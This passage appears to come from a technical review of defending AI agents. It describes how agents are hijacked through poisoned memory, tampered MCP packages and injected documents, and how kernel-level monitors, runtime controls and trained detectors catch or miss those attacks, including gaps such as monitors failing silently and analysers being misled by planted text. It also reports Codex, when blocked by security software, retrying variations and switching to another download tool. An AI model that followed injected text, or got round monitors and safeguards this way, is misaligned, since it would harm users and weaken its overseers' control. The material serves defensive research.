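Still, the CART and FIGS results show that size and timing carry some information. Each classifier flagged only 3 of the 32 normal sessions in which self-state changed, but a much larger share of the attacks it could score. This is consistent with the formal argument, which holds even if attacks and normal writes aren't equally common at every size. But the trained classifiers had an advantage because they had learned from other attacks in the same collection. An attacker who knows what normal writes look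 like can also try to imitate them.

Recovery worked best. Backups kept out of the agent's reach survived attempts to destroy them and reversed all eight tested attacks. Choosing which backup to restore remains unsolved. The latest one may already contain the planted note, while an older one lacks legitimate notes made since. The agent may also have used the planted note to write others. How much is lost by going back too far depends on the work. The agent changed an average of 0.15 self-state files per session when coding and 2.09 in operations work.

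### A change of conclusion between versions

The first version of the paper was more optimistic. It recommended locking the instruction and configuration files, running a detector fitted to each workload and making frequent backups, and described this combination as effective against most of the 23 attack types. It counted an attack type as covered if the locks blocked it or the detector usually caught it, regardless of false alarms. The locks also stopped most of the operations agent's legitimate work.

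The revised abstract no longer makes that claim. It states that the operating system can limit, observe, attribute and undo changes to self-state. Generic defences lack the context to decide which changes to accept. This is a better reading of the evidence, since a defence that disables the agent or floods its owner with alarms hasn't really dealt with the attack.

The first version also broke its results down by layer, whereas the revised one reports them by type of defence. The instruction files that define the agent's persona were easy to lock because the agent hardly ever changed them. The coding and research agents also left configuration alone, but the operations agent changed it constantly. Memory was the hardest layer to defend because every workload wrote to it. The attacks that the detector missed most often were modest changes to memory, like those the agent made in normal use.

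These results come from one agent program and four workloads chosen to differ from one another. With only five test scenarios per workload, the results are a weak basis for predicting false-positive rates elsewhere.

### The same write in different jobs

A write that is ordinary in one job may be odd in another, which is the reason for giving each workload its own baseline. The two size-and-timing detectors use the same formula and differ only in which normal sessions they learn from. For each file and kind of event, the detector calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the change in size, *s*. It does the same for the logarithm of the time gap, *t*. A new event's score is

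max( |*s* − μₛ| / σₛ , |*t* − μₜ| / σₜ ),

and a score of 2 or more raises an alarm. If the detector has never seen that kind of event on that file, the score is infinite.

Suppose an operations agent often edits its configuration file, with an average change of 300 bytes and a standard deviation of 150. An edit that adds 40 bytes after a typical interval scores |40 − 300| / 150, or about 1.7, and passes. If a coding assistant never touched that file during training, the same edit raises an alarm. With a single shared baseline, most examples would come from the operations agent because it writes more often, so the edit would pass on the coding assistant too.

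In the experiment, separate baselines reduced the number of flagged normal sessions from 10 to 7 out of 60. The lower end of the interval for attacks caught rose from 59% to 71%. The samples are small and the intervals overlap widely, so the gain may be partly due to chance. Chen and colleagues call it modest.

Separate baselines can also make detection worse. In the first version's tests, some large writes to memory stood out against the shared baseline but not against the operations agent's own, because that agent's normal writes varied so widely. Jobs with few writes provide too little data for a separate baseline. The coding agent made only about nine such writes in its 60 sessions (0.15 files per session), too few to estimate an average and a spread for each file.

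The method also requires the operator to know which job the agent is doing. If the same agent writes code in the morning and changes settings in the afternoon, each session needs a label identifying its job. That label must come from a source that planted text can't influence, or an attacker could pick the baseline most favourable to the attack.

### Where a difference remains

The argument applies only to actions within the agent's authorised scope. Chen and colleagues use the term cross-boundary attacks for actions outside that scope, such as contacting a forbidden address or modifying a protected process. Ordinary isolation works against these attacks because each operation can be recognised as forbidden from its description alone. A list of permitted servers that excluded the attacker's would have stopped the coding agent from sending out its machine's account list.

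Designers can also narrow an agent's scope while it runs. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the payment tool, and any attempt to use it would be a visible violation. However, the agent might also be unable to save notes about the email. David C adds that attackers will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

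Even when an operation is within scope, a monitor that also receives prompts and tool calls may be able to tell a hijacked action from a normal one, because the formal condition depends on what a particular monitor receives. *AgenticOS* (2026), another proposed operating system for agents, treats calls such as `open` and `connect` as neutral in isolation and would judge each external effect by whether it fits the declared task. Instead of general access to system calls, the agent would receive single-use capabilities created for that task, which applies Hardy's remedy to each task separately.

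If the declared task is to summarise a document, a write to the memory file is plainly out of place. But if the task is to save notes from the document, the instruction to pay suppliers right away may pass as one of the notes. The declaration therefore has to be specific enough to exclude the attack. It also has to come from the user or another trusted source, because a hijacked model could declare the attacker's task as its own.

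### Events that should have happened

Brömme proposes using the events that should accompany an action as context. Each expectation specifies a required event, who must perform it, what triggers it and when it is due. The monitor separately records whether it could have detected the event, which requires that the necessary recorders were running with no known gaps. A missing event is labeled "unobserved" if the monitor could have detected it and "unknown" otherwise.

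The match ratio is the number of due events the monitor has observed, divided by the number due. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and five events are due: a policy check, a risk assessment, human approval, the payment request and the bank's receipt. The monitor has observed the check, the assessment and the payment request, so the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6. A final review that isn't due yet doesn't count. The approval is marked unobserved because its recorder was working but logged no approval, while the receipt is marked unknown because the connection to the bank was down.

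If the approval recorder had also been down, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the payment would be much less suspicious. Brömme therefore wants unknown and violated expectations reported separately, and warns against treating the ratio as proof that a process was complete or correct.

The payment request may look the same to the kernel with or without approval, so the monitor uses the approval record to tell the two cases apart. This works only where someone has defined what the monitor should expect, and few users would want to approve every line an agent adds to its memory. The scheme also gives no meaningful assurance if the attacker controls the monitored process, all the recorders and the list of expectations. Brömme has not yet tested the scheme but outlines an experiment that would introduce skipped approvals, prompt injections and tampered evidence into realistic workflows and measure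 how many the monitor detects.

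## Recording an agent's actions from the kernel

Brömme's scheme needs at least some recorders that the attacker doesn't control. The agent's own log is a poor choice, partly because other programs running under the same user account can often edit it. A record that eBPF makes inside the kernel is harder to alter.

### How eBPF works

eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter) began as a way to filter network traffic and grew into a small virtual machine inside the kernel. A developer writes a short program and attaches it to a hook, which is a point in the kernel's operation such as the start of a process or the end of a file read. Whenever the kernel reaches that point it runs the program, which can note the process, the file and the time.

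A faulty program running in the kernel could crash the machine, so a component called the verifier analyses each program before the kernel loads it. As *Agent-Warden* explains, the verifier accepts a program only if it can establish that the program's execution is bounded, that it accesses only valid memory and that it uses the kernel's helper functions correctly. Accepted programs keep data between events in tables called maps and send records through a buffer to software outside the kernel, which stores and analyses them.

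An agent can't easily avoid these hooks, since it needs the kernel to open files and connections. It also can't easily remove the monitoring program, because loading and attaching eBPF programs takes privileges that ordinary accounts lack, though an agent running as root may have them. The records also need protection after they leave the kernel, such as copies on another machine. The verifier only protects the kernel from faulty programs and doesn't check that a monitor records the right events.

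### Joining the model's replies to system calls

Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight also captures the agent's conversation with the model, which recovers some of the meaning that a kernel record lacks.

The agent's conversation with the model is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight copies it where it is in plain text. Many programs pass outgoing text to a shared encryption library such as OpenSSL through the function `SSL_write`, and collect decrypted replies through `SSL_read`. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to both functions. Replies arrive in fragments as the model produces them, and software outside the kernel reassembles them. This requires no changes to the agent's code.

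A second eBPF program tracks process creation to build a tree of the agent and its descendants. It also records selected system calls, including `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`. A busy machine produces too many events to analyse, so a filter inside the kernel discards those from processes outside the tree.

AgentSight then joins the two streams using three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window 100 to 500 milliseconds long after a reply from the model, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call. If the model asks to read `report.txt` and a child process of the agent opens that file 40 milliseconds later, all three clues match. If a backup program opens the file at the same moment, the name and timing match, but the process doesn't descend from the agent.

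In the last step, AgentSight turns the joined events into a structured log and prompts a second language model to review it as a security analyst. The model returns a written assessment and a confidence score. Because this analysis is slow and costs money, it runs separately from the agent's work, so a harmful action may be over before the assessment arrives.

Zheng and colleagues tried the system on three cases. The first was the attack in which the coding agent sent out `/etc/passwd`. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the analysing model gave a high attack score and flagged a mismatch between the agent's actions and its stated goal. In the second case, which involved no attacker, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error, and the analysing model identified the loop. In the third, AgentSight recorded 3,153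 merged events from six coding agents working together, and the record showed that locks on shared files delayed some of the agents.

These cases show that the joined record can explain what happened. They give no detection rate, since there was only one attack, and no false-positive rate, since Zheng and colleagues report no set of harmless sessions for comparison. The researchers' claim that the three clues "definitively establish causal relationships" is too strong, because a program may open a file for an unrelated reason just after the model mentions it.

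The AgentSight paper measures overhead by running Claude Code, a coding agent, on three tasks with and without AgentSight. With it, exploring a repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% and compiling a project 0.4%. The paper's headline figure of less than 3% is the average of the three. Each task ran only three times in each condition, and the code-writing result reflects a difference of about one second in a task whose duration depends on how fast a remote model replies. The figures also exclude the overhead of the analysing model.

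The system calls are better protected than the conversation, although Zheng and colleagues describe their observation points as tamper-proof. The conversation is captured at the encryption library, which runs inside the agent's own process, where a code hijack may also be running. The operator also has to know which library each agent uses, or the library probes will capture nothing from that agent.

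### Following influence through files

AgentSight's clues work best when an action closely follows the model's reply. They help less when an agent leaves a file behind and an unrelated program reads it later. *Agent-Warden* covers that case. It doesn't read prompts or judge whether anything is harmful. It puts a mark on the agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
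- A marked process marks any regular file it writes to.
- A marked file marks any process that reads it.
- When a marked child process ends, its parent receives the mark.

If τ is 1 for a marked process or file and 0 for an unmarked one, an event that carries influence from *i* to *j* updates *j* as follows, where ∨ means "or":

new τⱼ = τⱼ ∨ τᵢ.

Later events can spread a mark but never remove it. The monitor applies the rules only after an operation succeeds, so a refused attempt to read a file doesn't create a false link. It attaches a file's mark to the inode, the kernel's internal record of the file, which stays the same when someone renames the file.

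The researchers tested this with a fixed chain of events that crossed from the agent to an unrelated program:

| Event | What receives the mark |
|---|---|
| The agent starts a script | The script |
| The script writes a temporary file | The file |
| The script has the file renamed | Nothing new; the file keeps its mark |
| `cat`, started by an unrelated monitoring script, reads the file | `cat` |
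| `cat` ends | The monitoring script |
| A marked process writes to `monitor.log` | `monitor.log` |

The monitor reconstructed the chain in all 30 runs on each of two kinds of processor, with each of two methods of storing the marks. Langfuse, a platform that collects the records an agent's software sends it, did not record the steps taken by the unrelated program. Langfuse can link programs that pass it a shared identifier, but nobody had set up the monitoring script to do so, so the comparison is weak evidence about Langfuse's quality. The test had a known right answer and included no attack to recognise among normal work, so it measured only whether the monitor follows its own rules.

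The overhead was 0.2 to 1.1% on an AMD desktop processor and 3.5% on a slower ARM64 chip. The workload repeated a burst of process and file operations 1,000 times. A real agent spends part of its time waiting for the model, so it might slow down less.

The monitor tracks ordinary file reads and writes, but not network connections or several other ways programs exchange data. In the credential theft by a third-party tool package, it would mark the hidden temporary file the package wrote but would not record the connection that sent the file's contents out. File marks also disappear when the machine restarts and sometimes when it runs short of memory. This is a serious gap for poisoned memory files, which may do harm days later.

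### Which actions a control checks

Both systems record actions. A runtime control also compares each action with a policy and can usually block it. It can check only actions that pass through the point where it is installed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measured how many actions pass through that point.

They first listed 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as calling a tool over HTTP, starting a program or handing a job to a scheduler. They drew up the list in discussion with two language models, so it may be incomplete. They then ran the same 15 test actions under eight arrangements of controls. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. A script replayed the actions through a real agent program with no model involved, which kept every run identical. Tracee, an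 eBPF sensor, recorded what happened on the machine during each run. They compared its record with each control's log to classify every action as checked, bypassed or prevented by some other barrier.

| Position of the control | Tool calls over HTTP | Tool calls to a local child process | The other eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway between agent and tools | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
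| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | Checked | Bypassed | Network actions prevented, the rest bypassed |
| The same, with local tools also routed through the gateway | Checked | Checked | Network actions prevented, the rest bypassed |
| Inside the agent software | Checked | Checked | Bypassed |
| ActPlane, a control in the kernel | Bypassed | Bypassed | Seven checked, one bypassed |

Toyoda and colleagues had calculated that a control in the kernel could check at least 13 of the 15 paths, yet ActPlane checked only seven of the 15 actions and none of the tool calls. Although the kernel handles the traffic of those calls, a control there checks only the operations for which someone has installed a hook. Kernel access therefore sets only an upper limit on what a product can check, and each product's actual coverage has to be demonstrated.

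On this workload, ActPlane and a control inside the agent software would together have checked 14 of the 15 actions, and a network block would have stopped the other one. This is the strongest evidence in the data for combining controls at different levels. Adding a gateway to the in-agent control did not increase coverage, because both check tool calls.

The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the claims about the others, such as background jobs and schedulers, come from analysis. An action counts as "checked" if the control examined it, even if the control then made the wrong decision. ActPlane blocked only one action, by killing a process at launch. King and colleagues separately tested how accurately a detector can recognise attacks from kernel evidence.

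System calls change far more slowly than agent software, which is partly why Zheng and colleagues prefer to monitor them, but a monitor may also depend on other details of the kernel. In the experiment by Toyoda and colleagues, ActPlane's eBPF programs failed to load on two of the kernel versions they tried, so they had to keep the test machine on a third.

### Tying an event to a session

Even a complete record of system calls doesn't show which session caused each one, a problem called attribution. An operator who finds a suspicious connection needs to know whose agent made it to revoke the right credentials and search the right conversation for planted text. Toyoda and colleagues point out that a kernel sensor alone can't identify the tool or the invocation behind an operation. Someone has to match its record against another record.

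Child processes are the easiest to attribute. The kernel reports which process started which, so a monitor can trace a shell command to the compiler it runs and the compiler's own helpers. But if one agent process handles several sessions in turn, all their events share an ancestor, so the monitor also needs a record of which session was open when each event occurred.

A monitor can't reliably tell which session an action belongs to from its time alone, because background jobs can keep running into a later session. If an agent starts a long download in the morning and the job is still writing files when the user opens a new session in the afternoon, those writes belong to the morning session. A monitor can handle this by labelling the job with its session when it starts and keeping that label. If the process that started the job ends first, Linux assigns the job a new parent, often a system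 process. The rule that marks a parent when its child ends may then mark the wrong process, a limitation that *Agent-Warden* acknowledges.

If the agent adds a nightly task, the scheduler starts it hours later as its own child process, so the task is not a descendant of the agent's process. The file rules can restore the link, since the agent wrote the schedule and the scheduler read it. But those rules, applied literally, would also mark the scheduler, and every task it started afterwards would inherit the mark, wrongly linking the agent to tasks that other people had set up.

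On a shared host, several agents may use one tool server at the same time, so a file the server opens could belong to any of their sessions. Timing soon stops helping to identify the right one. If ten sessions share the server and each receives a model reply every five seconds, an average of one reply arrives in any half-second, the longest window AgentSight uses. A simple mark doesn't identify the session either, because it shows only that some monitored agent influenced the file.

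Sending an identifier along with the work is more reliable. Toyoda and colleagues put one in each tool call and had the control copy it into its log. For actions that never reached the control, they fixed each action's target in advance and used the target to identify the action. Matching by target works in a laboratory, but two real sessions may well open the same file. Since MCP no longer supplies a session identifier, operators who want one in their tool calls have to add it themselves and make sure every tool server passes it on.

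### Trusting the kernel and the sensor

*Agent-Warden* trusts the kernel, the verifier, and the privileged software that loads the monitor. An attacker who gains control of the kernel can falsify the record at its source.

The verifier offers little help here because it checks a program only once, when the kernel loads it. Fuhriman (2026), in *MITRE's New Framework*, reports tests in which malicious activity went unnoticed because the eBPF program that logged system calls had silently stopped working. He gives no details of the tests, and he works for Invary, which sells kernel integrity checks. Still, his warning that a monitor may fail silently is sound, because an empty log can mean either that nothing happened or that the monitor wasn't recording.

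Fuhriman presents a framework from MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, as a way to secure the eBPF layer. MITRE (2026) released it for public review on 16 July 2026 with Invary, the company Fr0ntierX and the University of Kansas. The framework covers a broader subject, confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program's memory even from the cloud provider's software. Operators usually verify such a system when it starts. In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose to keep verifying it while it runs.

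The evidence has three layers: the hardware and its firmware, the software that the machine loaded, and the state of the running system. The second layer protects the sensor's files. The platform vendor supplies the approved fingerprints for the kernel and the monitoring software, and a customer's administrator can't replace them. In the third layer, the system repeats its checks every 60 seconds by default. It compares kernel structures, including the system call table, with a trusted copy. It also uses eBPF sensors to compare new processes and outgoing connections with lists of what the operator expects.

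Fingerprints of fixed tables don't reveal every way of redirecting a kernel function. In their draft, Spina and colleagues require products that leave this gap open to disclose it. They also allow a product to gather the kernel evidence with eBPF, which they describe as basic coverage, but the sensor and the check on it then depend on the same kernel. More thorough products use a specialised service to examine the structure of kernel memory.

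Their handling of missing reports is more convincing. Each report carries a signature and a number that always increases, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. If reports stop, the system treats the machine as untrusted after a recommended wait of twice the reporting interval, or two minutes at the default setting. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) explains that nothing can force a compromised reporter to announce a breach, so missing reports have to count as a failure. The timeout shows an operator when to stop relying on the record, but it won't prevent theft, because an agent can send out a file within two minutes.

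The framework doesn't address decision hijacks. Spina and colleagues place prompt injection outside its scope, and according to the annex, attacks that alter only data trigger no kernel or eBPF alarm. The annex also leaves empirical validation of its defences to future work.

### Hostile text in the monitor's input

The software that interprets the record can be attacked even if the kernel is sound. AgentSight's analysing model reads the agent's conversation, including text from web pages and documents that an attacker may have written. That text could influence the analyser just as it influences the agent. Brömme points out that the agent may have followed every rule in producing or passing on the text, so the monitor has no earlier violation to detect. A one-way connection prevents the agent from changing the monitor's settings, but the text still has to reach the analyser.

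Zheng and colleagues' successful case shows that the analyser could recognise an attack on another model. They don't report any test in which the planted text addressed the analyser itself, so it's unclear whether it could withstand such an attack. A monitor that only follows processes and files avoids this risk because it doesn't interpret text.

Brömme proposes limiting what the analyser can do and how much weight its verdict carries. It should run in isolation, unable to change the monitor's rules, use its credentials, edit stored evidence or block actions. Its verdict should enter the record as one claim among others, never as independent confirmation, because it is based on material the monitored agent supplied. He expects these measures to reduce the risk without removing it, because a misled analyser can still influence a finding wherever the rules use its verdict. Rules that don't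 depend on the analyser, such as a fixed list of permitted addresses, would still work.

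## An experiment comparing kernel and application evidence

A kernel record can reveal a hijack only if the hijacked session leaves different traces from a normal one. The argument about identical operations shows that some attacks leave the same traces as normal sessions, but not how common they are. King and colleagues investigated this by recording kernel and application evidence for the same sessions, then testing detectors on each kind alone and on both together. Their dataset, Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), contains 4,047 sessions.

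### Staging and recording the attacks

Each session ran the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in a fresh Docker container. The agent could read and write files, search text, run shell commands and fetch web pages. In about half the sessions it also had a third-party MCP server. The median session lasted just under nine seconds.

The researchers recorded system calls with `strace`, a standard Linux debugging tool. It attached to the first process in the container and followed all its descendants, logging 15 kinds of call. Each container had one session and one log, so the log showed which session an event belonged to. To check this, the researchers ran 30 sessions, three at a time, and gave each a tag that appeared in its commands and file names. None of the 8,240 recorded events carried another session's tag. The researchers also saved the agent's transcript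 and the list of tools that each MCP server offered at the start.

The researchers classified the attacks in two ways. Most of the 17 threat models combine a route with an aim, such as a poisoned file that gets the agent to leak credentials. An attack can arrive through a tampered MCP package, a file, a web page, the user's own prompt, a memory file, or a chain of retrieved documents and tool calls. The 12 mechanics group attacks by what they do, such as reading a credentials file or running an injected shell command, regardless of route.

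To create the tampered packages, the researchers made malicious changes to the source code of 31 real MCP servers. Every credential was fake, the attackers' addresses came from ranges that internet standards reserve for documentation, and a decoy in the lab intercepted outgoing traffic.

### Which sessions counted as attacks

An agent may ignore a planted instruction or never call a poisoned tool. For nearly every planted attack, King and colleagues therefore wrote a rule describing the evidence of success, for example that a process opened the credentials file and then sent data to the attacker's address. They scored the sessions as follows:

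| What happened | Sessions | Scored as |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody planted an attack | 1,225 | Normal |
| The planted attack produced its expected evidence | 1,358 | Attack |
| The agent never used the poisoned tool or content | 1,002 | Normal |
| The agent used it, but the expected evidence didn't appear | 396 | Left out |
| The agent used it, but the attack could leave no trace in either record | 66 | Normal |

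Scoring the 1,002 unused attacks as normal makes sense if the goal is to detect hijacked sessions. An operator may also want to know that a poisoned package is on the machine, and the detectors are much worse at that. To check this, the researchers rescored the seven trained detectors on attack types missing from their training data. Counting 356 of the 396 ambiguous sessions as attacks lowered AUROC by at most 0.045. Also counting 810 of the unused attacks lowered it by 0.08 to 0.18 in total.

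The scoring in the last row is harder to defend, because it counts a detector as correct when it raises no alert, even though the agent used the poisoned tool. These attacks alter what a tool returns, or hide information in the timing of calls or in blank spaces. In the tests on unfamiliar attacks, the researchers didn't score the 66 sessions but still used them as normal examples in training.

The success rules also come from the same records the detectors use. Of 141 attack designs, 70 have a rule that checks only kernel evidence, so by definition every successful session of these designs contains a telltale kernel event. That could favour kernel detectors. To check for this bias, the researchers kept only the 239 attack sessions whose main effect appeared in the application record. The neural detectors they tested still did better on unfamiliar attacks with kernel evidence than with application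 evidence. This makes the bias less worrying, though the 239 sessions include attacks that appeared in both records.

### Features and detectors

To compare sessions of different lengths, the researchers reduced each one to 86 numbers, 57 of them kernel features. For each of 14 kinds of system call, they took the count, its logarithm and its share of all calls, which gives 42 kernel features. The other 15 cover totals, ratios between calls, and the number of different addresses and file paths.

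The 29 application features include the length of the prompt, the number of tools and tool calls, the error rate, and how often tool descriptions and results contain phrases that sound like commands. None of the 86 features contains a particular file name or address, so an attacker can't evade them by renaming a file.

Four of the ten detectors use these numbers. AdaBoost and XGBoost combine many small decision trees. TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on tables of data, and they classify a new session by comparing it with labelled examples.

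The other six are language models, which receive the evidence as text. The application evidence is the tool list and the transcript. The kernel evidence is a short summary that gives the count of each system call, the addresses the session contacted and the names of its temporary files. The researchers prompted three Qwen3 models for a verdict, giving each one descriptions of attacks and 14 labelled sessions but no training for the task. They fine-tuned the other three models, which are smaller, on ACE.

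The experiment included two tests. In the easier one, the training data contained every type of attack. In the harder one, the researchers grouped the 12 attack mechanics into seven families, trained the detectors on six and tested them on the seventh, repeating this for each family. They also withheld from training the normal sessions that used the same tool servers as the test attacks. XGBoost's AUROC on combined evidence fell from 0.988 in the easier test to 0.850 in the harder one, so it was less reliable at detecting attack types missing from its training data.

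### Results on unfamiliar attacks

The table gives the average AUROC across the seven withheld families.

| Detector | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| TabICL | 0.636 | 0.764 | 0.801 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.741 | 0.723 |
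| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | 0.713 | 0.901 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco's default rules | – | 0.572 | – |

All ten detectors did better with kernel evidence alone than with application evidence alone. Adding kernel evidence to application evidence also improved every detector's results, and the 95% confidence interval for each gain lies above zero.

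The benefit of adding application evidence to kernel evidence is less certain. Seven detectors scored highest with both, but the interval for the improvement excludes zero only for AdaBoost, XGBoost, TabPFN and Qwen3-80B. Of the other three detectors, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-3B scored about 0.02 lower with both, which is well within the uncertainty, and only Llama clearly got worse.

King and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-3B was too small to handle the longer combined text, while Llama learned application details too specific to its training attacks. The second explanation fits Llama's results, because adding application text to kernel evidence slightly raised its score in the easier test with familiar attacks (from 0.977 to 0.984) but lowered its score on unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained each model with only one random seed, so they can't tell how much of the gap would remain in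 a second training run.

Llama's 0.922, the best score in the table, also depends heavily on names. The researchers replaced most addresses and temporary file names in its kernel summaries with placeholders and retrained it. AUROC fell to 0.759, almost the same as XGBoost's 0.750 on kernel features without names. An address or file name can be a legitimate clue, but one team wrote all the attacks, so Llama may partly have learned that team's habits. The reserved addresses probably explain little, since only 2.7% of attack sessions connected to one. Temporary file names are a likelier explanation, but the researchers didn't test the two separately.

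Application evidence might do better if the records were more complete. Only 2,871 of the 4,047 sessions include the user's original prompt, which a detector needs to judge whether an action served the user. When the researchers rescored only the sessions with a prompt, the six language models still did better with kernel or combined evidence than with application evidence. But the models had been trained on incomplete records, so this result doesn't show how useful the prompt could be.

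The untrained judges also depended on the attack descriptions and examples. Without them, the three Qwen3 models scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on combined evidence, about the same as guessing. An operator can't expect a general-purpose language model to find the attack from both logs alone.

### Rules written for servers

Falco is a widely used open-source monitor that checks system calls against rules. King and colleagues applied every default rule that their recordings could support. At least one rule fired in every session, so Falco flagged every attack and every normal session. The 0.572 in the table comes from ranking sessions by how many different rules they triggered.

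Falco's default rules fit long-running servers, where a new shell or a hidden temporary file is suspicious, but Claude Code routinely creates both. The rule against untrusted programs starting a shell fired in 99.3% of normal sessions and 99.2% of attacks. The rule against reading sensitive files fired in every normal session and every attack.

Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes the same problem on customers' Windows machines. Over seven days in June 2026, coding agents set off rules that the security company had written to detect human intruders, most often those for credential theft. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from its official site with `certutil`, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. When Sophos's software blocked it, Codex tried variations and then switched to another tool attackers favour. Analysts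 used to treat such persistence as a sign of a human intruder. Sophos doesn't report how many agent sessions raised no alert, so the false-positive rate can't be calculated from its data.

Rules that developers write for agents can do much better. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed rules to the system calls of agents using skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. The rules, such as a ban on reading private keys, caught four of the five categories of malicious skill tested and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Fifty runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The ban on reading private keys would also interfere with an agent that needs a key to log in to a server for its user.

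The Falco project has taken a different approach with Prempti, an experimental tool that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Prempti doesn't follow what a program does once it runs, as Grasso acknowledges in *Introducing Prempti*, and the agent's own log has the same gap.

### Which record shows which attack

The next table shows why combining the records usually helps. It gives the average AUROC of the ten detectors for each mechanic in the easier test, starting with the attacks where kernel evidence had the largest advantage.

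| Mechanic | Attack sessions | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent exfiltration through logging | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Audit-log poisoning | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Tampering with a tool's input format | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Shell command injection | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
| Resource exhaustion | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Preference manipulation | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
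| Direct reading of credentials | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Exfiltration by network redirect | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Output that directs a file write | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Multi-stage persistence | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Injection through tool descriptions | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Retrieval reference injection | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

In silent exfiltration through logging, a process reads the credentials and writes them to a log, where the attacker can collect them. Neither step appears in the transcript, so detection from application evidence is only slightly better than guessing. The kernel handles both the read and the write, and the extra system calls change the session's counts and ratios.

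In the reverse case, retrieval reference injection, the attacker plants text in a document that the agent retrieves, and the harm is in what the agent then writes. The agent can make the same system calls whether or not the document is poisoned, so the difference appears mainly in the transcript.

Preference manipulation steers the agent's choices, for example towards a tool the attacker favours. Each kind of evidence is weak alone (0.687 and 0.701), but together they reach 0.834. A slightly unusual tool description may mean little unless an unusual pattern of system calls accompanies it. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 29 attack sessions.

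Combined evidence did better than application evidence for all 12 mechanics and better than kernel evidence for all but silent exfiltration, where the difference was tiny. These results are averages from detectors trained on the same types of attack. King and colleagues didn't calculate averages for unfamiliar attacks, because the result for each mechanic would then depend on a single round of testing, in one case with only 11 attack sessions.

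### What the detectors respond to

A typical attack session looks much like a typical normal one in the kernel record. In each cell below, the first number is for normal sessions and the second for attacks.

| Per session | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs started | 7 / 7 | 24 / 26 | 63 / 23,453 |
| Connection calls | 29 / 31 | 51 / 67 | 259 / 93,907 |
| File-opening calls | 633 / 674 | 1,832 / 2,482 | 7,652 / 235,186 |
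| Different outside addresses | 11 / 11 | 13 / 20 | 40 / 41 |
| Different paths in `/tmp` | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 37 / 29,961 |

King and colleagues conclude that the separation comes almost entirely from the extreme values. The largest values probably come from the resource-exhaustion attacks, which run commands or fetch pages in a loop and make up 8% of the attack sessions. A simple limit on the number of programs would catch many of those loops but few thefts.

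Extreme values can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose one attack in ten had a higher count than every normal session, while the other nine were indistinguishable from normal. AUROC would then be only

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

With kernel features, XGBoost scored 0.750 on unfamiliar attacks and 0.931 on familiar ones. It must also use combinations of features that look ordinary individually, such as a normal number of writes in a session with unusually few reads.

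The order of the system calls added little. The researchers trained four neural networks on the raw stream of calls, only two of which used the order. On unfamiliar attacks, all four scored between 0.517 and 0.578. The lowest score came from a network that learned which call normally follows which, an updated form of the stored-sequence method Forrest and colleagues used for `sendmail`. BERT, a language model fine-tuned on the short kernel summaries, scored 0.836.

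One likely reason is that agent sessions are short and varied, so normal work contains many unfamiliar sequences. The stored-sequence method had the same difficulty with OpenClaw. Order could still be useful, however. Two neural networks trained from scratch on the kernel features without order information also scored only about 0.63, so a few thousand sessions may be too little data for this type of model.

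### Transfer to another agent

A detector that learns Claude Code's behavior may fail on a different agent. To test this, King and colleagues recorded 592 more sessions with Mistral's Devstral 2 model running in a small agent program of their own. They gave each detector ACE sessions from one attack family, then tested it on the new agent's sessions from the same family. They did this for five of the seven families.

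| Detector | Evidence | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Both | 0.998 | 0.993–1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kernel | 0.849 | 0.605–1.000 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.842 | 0.718–0.995 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.662 | 0.418–1.000 |

The researchers traced TabPFN's poor score to one feature, the number of different paths in `/tmp`. Claude Code stores working files there, so the count was above zero in every ACE session. The new agent program keeps tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. TabPFN's training data contained no zeros, and the model treated a zero as strong evidence. XGBoost depends less on any single feature and performed better. A software update that moves an agent's temporary files could cause the same failure in a deployed detector, without any attack.

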